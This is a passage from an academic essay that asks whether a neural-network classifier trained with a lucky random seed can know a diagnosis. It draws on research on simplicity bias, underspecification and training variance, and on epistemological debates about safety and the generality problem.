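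They conclude that the bias toward simplicity that matters in practice comes from training rather than from the untrained network. This seems too strong, although their results show that the whole training recipe matters. As Peleg and Hein note, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change which answers a network like theirs gives. The starting scale may therefore affect how training proceeds much more than it affects which functions the untrained network is likely to compute. If so, training could erase the effects of the starting scale while preserving the architecture's bias.

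Das and colleagues also averaged over seeds, so their study provides little evidence about how individual seeds differ. The differences that D'Amour and colleagues measured between seeds suggest that a pipeline could reach 94.2% at every scale and still produce networks that rely on different features.

### Simple features that are unsound

A preference for simple functions, however strong, would help only if the simple functions were the sound ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only colour will get polar bears wrong but almost every other picture right. One that uses shape could classify nearly all the pictures correctly, including those of polar bears, but it is more complex.

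To study such cases, the researchers built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. In one, every picture had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph at the bottom. A zero always came with a car and a one with a lorry, so a network could use either half. The trained networks relied on the digits. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the pictures, but didn't change when they shuffled the photographs. This held for four modern architectures. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

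In their artificial datasets, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. When the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each able to predict the class perfectly, the network relied only on the simple one. They proved that training a basic type of network leads to this result with high probability. They also found it with several optimisers and common techniques for preventing overfitting.

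In the most troubling result, a simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while complex features were always right. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy. When the simple feature was also present, they relied on it, ignored the complex ones, and got about 95% of the test examples right. They got between 98% and nearly 100% of the training examples right, so they must have memorised many of the examples where the simple feature was wrong. If these results carry over to real scans, a network could rely on a simple mark even when the lesion is a better predictor.

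It isn't clear how far these results carry over to real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that such experiments use partly artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They define features for networks with one hidden layer and establish simplicity bias in those networks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of the bias depend on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes one based on frequency. Shah and colleagues present the link to failures on real data as a conjecture. Features in real data also seldom differ as clearly as a digit and a photograph do.

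Harm doesn't require an obvious shortcut, either. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, argue that a network can do worse on one group than another, even when the data contains equal numbers of both, only because one group's examples are more complex for it.

### Changing what counts as simple

Shah and colleagues attribute the bias to SGD and similar methods. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace it mainly to the architecture, specifically the activation function, a small calculation that each neuron applies to its total input. The usual choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Teney and colleagues replaced it with functions fitted to particular datasets. To fit each one, they repeatedly trained a network with the function held fixed, measured how well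 the network did on validation data, and adjusted the function to improve the result.

The study covered more than twenty datasets. For image classification, the fitted activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, and some were almost the same as a smooth version of ReLU that is already widely used. They helped a good deal on tabular data, where a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. They also helped on tasks that required predicting a number and on arithmetic puzzles. In most of these cases, the better networks had learned more complex functions.

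Teney and colleagues also used pictures that combined a digit with a photograph, this time with ten classes. With ReLU, the network relied entirely on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance. It relied more on the photograph with one fitted activation function and more on the digit with another. The optimiser was the same, so SGD didn't inevitably produce the bias towards the digit. But the optimiser still had some influence, because with enough training the networks drifted back towards the simpler feature.

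This experiment gives the best evidence that developers can control which features a network favours. But to find an activation function that favoured the photograph, Teney and colleagues used validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the answer. They could not have learned which half to favour from the original training data. Developers at the hospital would also need some scans in which the lesion appears without the mark or the mark without the lesion, and they could use those scans simply to test the classifiers they already had.

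### When simplicity and soundness coincide

Suppose the hospital's pipeline has a strong simplicity bias and the mark is much simpler to detect than the lesion. Then all hundred seeds produce mark classifiers, which are right only 55% of the time at clinics without marks. The result no longer depends on the luck of the seed, but the chance of getting a sound classifier has fallen from one in five to almost zero. The developers would also lose a useful warning, because retraining the network with more seeds would never produce a different result.

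Now suppose the lesion is much simpler, so that all hundred seeds produce lesion classifiers. This satisfies almost everyone who thought the seed was a problem. The classifier's correct answers are safe even if we count other seeds as close possibilities, as long as none of those seeds is bad. The pipeline is a reliable source of lesion classifiers, as Goldman would require, and a doctor who learns about the seeds has no reason to lower her confidence.

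But it may still be luck, in the data rather than the seed, that the simpler feature was also the sound one. If the technicians had set the scanner to print a large black square instead of a faint mark, the square might have been simpler than the lesion, and all hundred classifiers would then have relied on it. That is a small change too, so anyone who thinks a lucky seed rules out knowledge needs to explain why a lucky choice of mark does not. Schechter's demand for an explanation of reliability also applies here, because a pipeline that always gives the same result can still be reliable by accident.

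One possible explanation is that the world is simple enough for simple rules to be true of it. Teney and colleagues accept that this makes simplicity a good guide on average, but their results show that it isn't always the best guide for a particular task. Another explanation is that researchers have spent years choosing architectures that work. Teney and colleagues say ReLU suits image classification because researchers settled on it by trial and error, largely on tasks of that kind. This resembles the reply that evolution explains why our eyes are reliable. But researchers mostly compared architectures by their accuracy on held-out data, which doesn't show whether a network relies on features that will keep working elsewhere. They may therefore have chosen biases that prevent memorising without preventing shortcuts.

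When the training data is varied, the same bias towards simpler functions can explain why a model relies on the lesion, because a shortcut that differs from place to place is more complicated to describe. Suppose that describing one hospital's mark takes 10 bits and describing the lesion takes 35. With scans from a single hospital, the mark function is 25 bits simpler, which makes it about 34 million times more likely if we again treat the limit as exact and a as 1. If the scans instead come from four hospitals, each with its own unrelated mark, a function that relies on marks has to cover all four, which takes 40 bits. The lesion still takes 35, so the lesion function is now 32 times more likely, and about 97% of seeds will lead to it.

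Developers who collected their data with this in mind could explain why their pipeline favours the lesion without appealing to luck in the seed or the mark. But they could not be sure that it worked. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and memorised the exceptions, so a network might learn three of the four marks and memorise the scans from the fourth hospital. And if all four hospitals had bought the same scanner, the shortcut would be as simple as before.

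## Whether the method is the trained network or the training procedure

People who think a lucky seed is harmless and people who think it can deprive a network of knowledge can agree about everything that happened at the invented hospital, including that most of the seeds were bad and that the developers were lucky to get a lesion classifier. They disagree about what to hold fixed when asking how easily an answer could have been wrong. If we hold the trained network fixed, only the patients, scans and angles vary, but if we hold only the training procedure fixed, the seed varies too. Before we can apply the safety condition, we have to say whether the method is the trained network or the training procedure.

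### One classifier, two error rates

If the method is the trained network, the lesion classifier's error rate on unmarked scans is 6%. If the method is to train a network with an arbitrary seed and use whatever comes out, the error rate is an average over the seeds:

0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 45% = 37.2%.

On scans like those in the validation set, every classifier is wrong 5% of the time, so the average is

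0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 5% = 5%.

The choice of method therefore matters only if the two sorts of classifier give different answers in some nearby cases. At the original hospital, whether such cases are nearby depends on how easily the scanner could fail to print the mark.

An error rate is only a rough guide to safety, because safety depends on how close the errors are as well as how many there are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson, two other leading defenders of safety, allow no false beliefs in any close world, while Pritchard allows a few outside the very closest ones. If the lesion classifier's errors mostly concern ill patients with no visible lesion, its answer about a patient with an obvious lesion can be safe by either standard.

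Whether an answer is safe also depends on which false beliefs we count. On Sosa's version of safety, a belief is unsafe only if that same belief could easily have been false. Suppose that the lesion classifier correctly outputs "disease" for an unmarked scan. With a bad seed, the output would have been "no disease", which is a different belief. Mark classifiers hardly ever output "disease" without a mark, so even if we vary the seed, the belief that this patient is ill is true in nearly all the runs that produce it. By Sosa's test, the answer is therefore safe whether the method is the network or the procedure. The eighty bad runs make it unsafe only if we also count errors in other propositions, as Pritchard does. The output "no disease" can be unsafe even by Sosa's test if we vary the seed, because if a healthy patient could easily have been ill, a mark classifier would have given the same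 output and been wrong.

### Whether a past draw is still a danger

One reason to hold the seed fixed is that it has already been drawn by the time a scan arrives. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, argues that someone can form a belief safely even if she was in danger of error a moment earlier. He compares her to someone who finds her gas mask just in time as her house fills with poisonous gas. She nearly died, but she can breathe safely once the mask is on.

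Bogardus uses this point against a case by Juan Comesaña. Judy stands at a crossroads and directs guests to a Halloween party at Andy's house. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so Judy is to give Michael the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party. One guest nearly dresses up as Michael but decides against it, and Judy's directions take him to the party. Comesaña thinks that this guest knows where the party is, although his belief is unsafe. Bogardus replies that the belief is safe, because by the time the guest asks the way, he looks nothing like Michael. We could similarly say that the danger of the lesion classifier relying on the mark ended when the developers drew a good seed, perhaps months before this patient's scan.

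But a past danger can still be relevant. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally sees red shoes under red lights in a showroom. The owner could easily have put out white shoes, which would have looked the same to her. Sally doesn't know that the shoes are red, even though the owner chose them before she arrived. If close worlds had to share our whole past, some beliefs would also count as safe for no good reason. If someone correctly remembers going to the gym yesterday, her belief would be safe however bad her memory is, because she went to the gym in every world with the same past.

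If we hold the whole past fixed, the patient's disease and the mark on the scan stay fixed along with the seed, and even a mark classifier's correct answer counts as safe. Someone who thinks the seed is harmless therefore needs a reason to hold the seed fixed while letting the patient and the scanner vary. The natural reason is that the seed helped to produce the method, whereas the method is applied to the scan. But this assumes that the method is the trained network. If the method is the whole training procedure, drawing the seed is the first step in forming the belief, so any danger it poses arises within the method.

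### Atomic Clock

Bogardus also describes a case where the danger is still present when the person forms her belief. Smith's office has the world's most accurate clock, and she knows how good it is. Its sensor detects changes in caesium atoms. Someone has left a radioactive isotope nearby that could decay at any moment, which would freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith always checks the clock when she arrives, nearly always between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she arrives at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, and correctly believes that it is 8:22.

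Bogardus thinks Smith obviously knows the time. The clock is working perfectly, she has excellent reasons to trust it, and it is no accident that its reading is right. But the isotope could easily have decayed already, and she could easily have arrived a minute earlier or later and read 8:22 from a stopped clock. Her belief is unsafe, so Bogardus concludes that knowledge doesn't require safety.

If he is right, someone can accept that the method is the training procedure, with its error rate of 37.2%, and still hold that the lesion classifier knows the patient is ill. An opponent would need some condition on knowledge other than safety to show that it doesn't.

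The case may also support the claim that mark classifiers can know a patient is ill. Suppose that a technician at the original hospital is about to switch off the marks but hasn't done so yet. The mark is still an excellent sign of disease, just as Smith's clock is still an excellent guide to the time. If a mark classifier correctly outputs "disease" at that moment, its output is unsafe in the same way as Smith's belief. Smith has the advantage of knowing that her clock is a good one, while the classifier has no information about how reliable the mark is. Anyone who thinks that Smith knows the time but the classifier doesn't know that the patient is ill has to rely on that difference or find another.

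Safety theorists can also deny that Smith knows. Zhao (2025), in *Safety and Future Dependence*, observes that debates about unsafe knowledge often reach a stalemate for this reason, and offers a dilemma that doesn't rely on intuitions about who knows. If safety theorists accept that people in such cases have knowledge, then some knowledge is unsafe. If they deny it, their theory implies that whether someone knows something now might depend on the future, which Zhao finds implausible. This is less of a problem for someone who denies knowledge because of the seed, since the seed was drawn before the scan arrived.

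### Broncano-Berrocal's principle

Fernando Broncano-Berrocal agrees that Smith knows the time, but thinks that her belief is safe. On his view, reading a working clock and reading a stopped clock are different methods, even if Smith can't tell which one she is using. Her actual method could not easily have misled her, although she could easily have used a worse one. Bogardus and Marxen (2013), in *Yes, Safety is in Danger*, set out and criticise his rule for telling methods apart, which he calls R4. It counts m₁ and m₂ as the same method if and only if

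- they are equally reliable overall, for the same propositions and the same range of circumstances;
- they have the same kind of basis, such as vision, testimony or memory;
- the circumstances in which the person uses m₂ are among those in which m₁ is reliable.

Broncano-Berrocal argues that the stopped clock fails the conditions about reliability and circumstances. Suppose we apply R4 to the hospital, and the range of circumstances includes clinics without marks. The lesion and mark classifiers then use different methods, because they are not equally reliable, so the eighty bad runs don't make the lesion classifier's answers unsafe.

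But R4 has odd consequences. Bogardus and Marxen consider tyromancy, or telling the future from the patterns in curdling cheese. Tyromancy isn't reliable in any circumstances, so no use of it can meet R4's condition about circumstances. Nobody can then use tyromancy twice, and even a single use isn't the same method as itself. If a tyromancer happens to predict an election correctly, there are no close worlds in which the same method leads to a false belief, so the prediction is safe under R4. The same problem arises for a mark classifier at a clinic without marks. The classifier isn't reliable there, so under R4 it would use a new method for every scan, and each time it labelled a healthy patient "no disease", its answer would be safe.

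R4 also implies that no method can fail because of the conditions in which someone uses it. A pocket calculator works well on a desk and badly at the bottom of the sea. We would normally say that using it is the same method in both places, but R4 counts two methods. In other cases, R4 fails to separate methods that are different. Children can learn to multiply with the usual columns or with a lattice of boxes, and if the two techniques are equally reliable in the same conditions, R4 counts them as one method. If we consider only the original hospital, R4 also counts lesion and mark classifiers as one method, because both work from images and classify 95% of scans correctly there.

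Bogardus and Marxen also compare Atomic Clock with a case in which Henry looks at the only real barn in an area full of barn façades. The textbook verdict is that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, though some epistemologists disagree. Broncano-Berrocal accepts the verdict because Henry could easily have looked at a façade and been fooled. But if reading a stopped clock is a different method from reading a working one, looking at a façade should be a different method from looking at a barn. Henry's belief would then be safe, even if he had already mistaken forty façades for barns that day.

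The dispute depends partly on two conflicting intuitions, which Broncano-Berrocal illustrates with a taxi driver called Terry. Riding with Terry is a reliable way to get home when he is sober and a terrible one when he is drunk. We may feel that these are two ways of getting home, or one way in different circumstances. Bogardus and Marxen find both intuitions somewhat appealing, but conclude that there is a single method because of the problems with R4.

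Someone who thinks the seed is harmless doesn't need R4, though. Philosophers call a way of telling methods apart internal if two people who are exactly alike inside always count as using the same method. Smith would be the same inside whether her clock was working or stopped, so Broncano-Berrocal has to appeal to something outside her to tell her methods apart. A lesion classifier and a mark classifier have different weights, so we can tell their methods apart internally. We can also agree with common sense about the calculator, because a lesion classifier uses the same method at every clinic, even though it does worse where the scans are blurred.

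The method depends on facts outside the network only if it is the training procedure. In that case, two identical networks use different methods when one hospital drew its network at random and the other screened out the mark classifiers. This isn't absurd, since many epistemologists accept external differences between methods, but it does mean that the objections to R4 don't support including the seed.

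### Whether any fixed rule will work

Other defenders of safety reject R4 but still think outside factors help determine a person's method. They look at what normally causes beliefs of that kind, what the person means to rely on, and what the faculty or instrument is for. Nobody would call a car engine unreliable just because it stops under water. On this approach, Smith's method is reading her working clock, since that is how she normally finds out the time, so her belief is safe. To avoid counting Henry's belief as safe too, they add that the object of a belief is never part of the method. Henry's method can't be "looking at a real barn", because that method could never give him a false belief about barns.

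At the hospital, the normal cause of the answers is the network that the developers installed, so this approach supports treating the network, rather than the training procedure, as the method. But if the hospital trained a new network with a new random seed every morning, the normal cause would arguably include the draw of the seed.

Some epistemologists doubt that any fixed rule for deciding what counts as the same method can give the right results. Suppose Lucy sees a dachshund and believes there is an animal in front of her, but could easily have seen a fake weasel instead and believed the same thing. If her method is simply vision, her belief is unsafe. Yet she can see that it is a dachshund, and surely she knows that it is an animal. Counting seeing a dachshund and seeing a fake weasel as different methods would make her belief safe, but a barn and a façade are also different kinds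 of thing, so the same rule would imply that Henry knows he is looking at a barn.

One response is to give up the search for a rule and let the context determine which errors matter. A hospital manager choosing between suppliers cares how often each supplier's pipeline returns a bad classifier, while a doctor with a scan cares about the network that has read it. Each could be right in their own context. But then whether the lesion classifier knows that the patient is ill depends on who is asking and why, which many people on both sides would find hard to accept.

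### The generality problem

Reliabilists face the same difficulty, which they call the generality problem, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it also arises for safety. *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (Olsson 2016) explains that each event of forming a belief happens only once, so it makes no sense to ask how reliable that event is in itself. Only a type of event can be reliable, and every event belongs to many types. For example, Jones reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery, and believes it. He has formed this belief by reading a local newspaper, which is probably reliable, but also by reading, which may not be reliable enough for knowledge.

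A type so narrow that it contains only this event is completely reliable if the belief is true and completely unreliable if it is false. A very broad type covers good and bad beliefs alike. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argue that the rule for choosing the type must be principled, give plausible verdicts, and stay within the spirit of reliabilism.

The lesion classifier's reading of an unmarked scan belongs to many types too:

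| Type of process | Error rate on unmarked scans |
|---|---|
| This network reading this very scan, once | 0% if the answer is right, 100% if it is wrong |
| This network reading unmarked scans | 6% |
| A classifier from this pipeline reading unmarked scans | 37.2% |

Olsson suggests testing whether the problem arises in practice. Researchers could show two groups the same films of people forming beliefs in everyday situations. One group would judge whether each belief was justified, and the other whether it was formed reliably. If the two groups' judgments matched, that would suggest that people can judge reliability without an explicit rule for choosing types. Such an experiment might work well for a woman looking at a tree in daylight, but it would probably be less helpful for neural networks, because most people have no settled way of describing what a network does.

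### Algorithms, parameters and weights

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons tries to solve the generality problem by taking the types from cognitive psychology. An algorithm, in his sense, is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. Looking up the answer in a table, repeated addition, and long multiplication are different algorithms for multiplying two numbers. A parameter is a general psychological variable that affects processing in a lawlike way, such as the person's level of attention or the quality of the image reaching the eye. Two events belong to the same type if and only if they involve the same complete algorithm and the same parameter values.

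On this account, seeing something different doesn't by itself mean using a different process. Recognising a dog and recognising a cat involve the same algorithm if no brain damage could destroy one ability without destroying the other. This keeps process types from becoming so narrow that a process counts as reliable whenever the belief it produces is true.

Lyons was writing about human minds, so we have to decide where a network's learned weights fit in his scheme. Engineers call the weights "parameters", and there is some case for treating them as parameters in Lyons's sense too, since all hundred networks carry out the same sequence of multiplications and additions with different numbers. But a single weight is probably too small to be one, because it is unlikely to have its own general law. Lyons does count as a parameter the relative weight that our visual system gives to different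 cues when we judge distance. How heavily a network relies on the lesion rather than the mark looks like a parameter of that kind.

We can also describe the networks at a higher level. One kind bases its answer on whether it detects damaged tissue, and the other on what is in the corner of the image. These are different step-by-step procedures, and the weights determine which one a network carries out, so at this level of description the weights are part of the algorithm.

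Either answer lets us tell the classifiers apart. A type of process includes both the algorithm and the parameter values, so a lesion classifier and a mark classifier use different types whether we count the weights as part of the algorithm or as parameter values. The twenty lesion classifiers may all share one type if their weights differ only in ways that have no general effect on processing.

Lyons's scheme also implies, plausibly, that the mark classifiers' correct answers at clinics without marks are unjustified. He imagines someone who "multiplies" numbers by adding them. This person correctly concludes that 2 × 2 = 4, but isn't justified, because the same process nearly always gives the wrong answer. A mark classifier that labels a healthy patient "no disease" at such a clinic is correct in much the same way.

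The hundred networks are separate mechanisms, whereas the person who adds uses one mechanism for every sum. The developers could delete all eighty mark classifiers without changing any of the lesion classifier's answers. This is why the lesion classifier is not comparable to one of that person's answers, though someone who thinks the seed matters might call both lucky successes of an unreliable pipeline.

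This doesn't quite settle the matter, because Lyons deliberately leaves open how far back in time a process goes. He mentions the question of whether an acquired process needs a reliable origin, as Goldman required, but sets it aside. His scheme can sort the networks if we assume that the process begins when the scan arrives, but it gives no reason for that assumption.

### Running the network without its pipeline

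There is a practical argument that the process begins with the scan. When training ends, the developers save the weights in a file. They can copy this file to a computer that has no training data, optimiser or record of the seed, and the lesion classifier will give the same answers as before. If the method works just as well without the training pipeline, it is hard to see how the pipeline can be part of it.

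The best argument for treating the training procedure as the method is that the weights don't explain everything. They explain why the network outputs "disease" for this scan, but not why the hospital ended up with a network that relies on the lesion. To explain that, we have to mention the procedure and the lucky draw. But we would also have to mention the hospital's decision to use machine learning, which nobody considers part of the classifier's method. Defenders of this view still have to explain why the draw is part of the method if the decision isn't.

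Memory may give us a reason to look back at how a belief was first formed. Suppose a schoolboy guesses the date of a battle, happens to be right, and remembers the date for thirty years. His memory is excellent, but he still doesn't know when the battle took place, because he began with a guess. If the lesion classifier's weights store a belief, roughly that lesions mean disease, and the classifier applies it to each scan, then any fault in how training produced that belief carries over to its answers. But if the weights give the classifier an ability, like our ability to recognise faces, there may be no earlier belief whose faults could carry over.

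A scan classifier seems better described as an ability, because it turns images into answers without any obvious step that uses a general claim. A network that first wrote down a rule and then derived its answers from it would be harder to classify. So for a network that developers train once and then don't change, the method is most plausibly the network itself.

The case for including the procedure is stronger if training continues after deployment. Suppose the hospital trains a new classifier every month with a new seed. On average, a clinic without marks will have a lesion classifier for only two or three months of the year. The method used to read a scan in March may still be just March's network. But a doctor who trusts "the hospital's classifier" from one month to the next, without checking what has changed, is relying on the procedure, so her method does have an error rate of about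 37%.

### Predictions that every seed gets right

Safety depends on whether a belief could easily have been false, not directly on which features led to it. Suppose the original hospital's scanner almost never fails to print the mark, and nobody plans to use the classifiers elsewhere. A patient with the disease has a scan that shows both the lesion and the mark. All hundred classifiers output "disease", and they would do the same for any slightly different scan of this patient. The answer is equally safe whether the method is the network or the procedure, even though eighty of the classifiers reached it by a shortcut.

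Some defenders of safety would accept that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Williamson treats looking at someone's wedding ring as one method if she reliably wears it and as another if she doesn't. We can learn that a woman is married from a ring she never takes off, although the ring doesn't make her married, and the mark at this hospital is like that ring.

Researchers can measure how often networks from different seeds disagree, but a low rate of disagreement would not show that the networks rely on sound features. If a strong simplicity bias made the networks from all hundred seeds rely on the mark, the error rate would be 5% at the original hospital and 45% at clinics without marks, whether we counted the network or the procedure as the method. Anyone who thinks that the mark classifiers lack knowledge even at the original hospital therefore needs an objection other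 than a lack of safety. One possible objection is that the scanner prints the mark only because a member of staff has already seen the lesion, so a mark classifier just reproduces that person's finding.

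## How far the seed decides which features a classifier uses

In the invented hospital, changing the seed can make a classifier rely on the mark instead of the lesion. The best-known evidence on how often this happens in real training comes from experiments that D'Amour and colleagues ran in 2020. They began with a model that has only two unknown numbers and is simple enough to work through by hand.

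The model describes an epidemic in a population of N people. An infected person stays infectious for D days on average, and would infect β people a day if everyone could still catch the disease. If S people can still catch it, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

Early in the epidemic, S/N is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can therefore estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3 a day. But each early patient infects βD others, which is 2.5 people for the first pair of values and 4 for the second. At the peak, about 23% of the population is infected for the first pair and about 40% for the second.

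D'Amour and colleagues generated artificial case counts from this model, so its form was right. They fitted β and D to the early counts by gradient descent, and the pair they got depended on the starting value of D. Some pairs matched the early counts equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists deal with this with the help of outside information, such as studies of how the virus develops in patients.

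The second example used real data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, so each variant in a cluster predicts a trait about as well as its neighbours, and researchers usually keep just one per cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting the pressure inside a person's eye, each with a different random choice of variants. All the scores did about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both and 0 no relation. Choosing the score that did best on British participants therefore helped little in finding one that did well on non-British participants.

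### Fifty networks trained on the same photographs

In the largest image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy on the validation photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all starting from one network already trained on a much bigger collection. These copies differed in the seed for the last stage of training and in how the researchers drew the new starting weights.

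They then tested all the networks on damaged versions of the photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
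| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed over twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. This is good evidence that the seed affects something validation accuracy doesn't measure.

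Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 copies' accuracy by 56 points on average, far more than the standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds. With so small a spread, none of the fifty can have got more than about 37% right. All of them performed badly, some slightly worse than others, whereas at the invented hospital one classifier in five loses only a point when the mark disappears. Switching from ResNet-50 to BiT raised accuracy on pixelated photographs by 36 points, fifteen times the standard deviation between ResNet-50 seeds, so for this kind of damage the rest of the training pipeline mattered far more than the seed.

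D'Amour and colleagues also found that pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. But the copies were also wrong much more often on ObjectNet, and the disagreement rate was about two-thirds of the error rate on both sets. With so many possible labels, two networks that are both wrong will often give different wrong answers. The extra disagreement may therefore just reflect harder photographs, and doesn't show that the copies relied on different features.

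Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random weights at the start of the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on images from familiar cameras, and chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed for the new one.

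D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to recognise skin conditions and compared their accuracy on patients with different skin types. The networks' accuracy varied more on some skin types than overall. For three of the four types tested, the small number of images could explain the extra variation. For the fourth, chance would produce that much variation only 3% of the time. But with four such tests, the probability of getting at least one result like that by chance is about 11%. They call these results exploratory, and the evidence from the eye images is stronger.

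### How much of the spread is noise

Networks that differ only in their seeds can get different scores even if none is really better than the others. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest training length, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

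To check whether picking the best-scoring networks would help, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The networks in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

The networks' errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. A network with a high score had been lucky on more of these difficult images. After allowing for this luck, Jordan estimated that the networks' accuracy on unlimited data from the same source had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, compared with about 0.15 on the test set.

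Jordan also derived a simple formula for classifiers with two possible answers. If all seeds are equally good, the variance of their scores on n test cases is roughly

error rate / 2n.

The formula assumes that the share of networks choosing an answer matches how often that answer is right, which is approximately true in practice. If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time, its accuracy on 100 test images would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, even though no seed was better than another.

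This noise can affect comparisons between medical-imaging methods. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated such comparisons, assuming that each method's performance varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. They found that an apparent advantage of about one point is unreliable however large the test set, and that only differences of more than three points give much confidence. But they took the one-point figure from studies with 16 to 188 test images, and by Jordan's formula, noise alone could produce that much variation in accuracy on test sets of this size. Most of the studies measured performance in other ways than accuracy, so the comparison is rough, but it casts doubt on the claim that a larger test set wouldn't help. Sanchez and colleagues expect less overall variation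 on larger test sets, though they think it may persist within groups of patients.

Jordan's argument is much weaker against underspecification, which already assumes that all seeds do about equally well on data from the original source and concerns how they differ on other data. Jordan found real differences there too, but doesn't know what causes them. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of object. With that much variation, a typical batch of 50 runs contains two networks whose accuracy on sketches differs by over a point. The other exception was unstable training, as with one language model.

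The same reasoning applies to the pixelated photographs. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so independent errors would give the ResNet-50 copies a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, so some copies really were better at recognising pixelated photographs.

Luck can also affect individual answers when networks have equal average accuracy. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single bit in a network's starting weights, and the resulting networks differed as much as if every source of randomness had changed. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed this, although the effect depended on how long training lasted. If the method is the whole training procedure, a network that correctly classifies the image that 64% of runs get wrong could very easily have been mistaken,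 so its answer is unsafe. The seed may therefore undermine knowledge of difficult cases but not easy ones, even when every network has the same overall accuracy and perhaps relies on much the same features.

### Counting conflicting predictions

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, propose two ways to measure how much equally good models conflict. Both compare a baseline model, h₀, with the other models in its Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one of these models gives a different answer from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if developers replaced the baseline with one of the others. For n cases,

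ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match.

The smallest example has 100 cases in four equal groups, defined by which of two features each case has. The right answer is "yes" if a case has exactly one of the features. Even the best linear models, which add up weighted features and apply a threshold, each get one group wrong.

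| 25 cases with | Right answer | Model A (baseline) | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Only the second feature | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only the first feature | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both features | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Replacing A with any other model changes the answers for two groups, so the discrepancy is 50%. But for every group, at least one model gives a different answer from A, so everyone's answer depends on the choice of model and the ambiguity is 100%.

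Two models can give different answers to a yes-or-no question only if one of them is wrong. The discrepancy therefore can't exceed the margin that defines the Rashomon set plus twice the baseline's error rate, so more accurate models can disagree on fewer cases. In the example, this limit is 50%, and the models reach it.

Marx and colleagues applied these measures to eight American datasets on reoffending. One came from an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether people will reoffend. For 5,380 people in that dataset, the best linear model had an error rate of 32.7% in predicting rearrest. Among all linear models with an error rate within one percentage point of that, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy was 17%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

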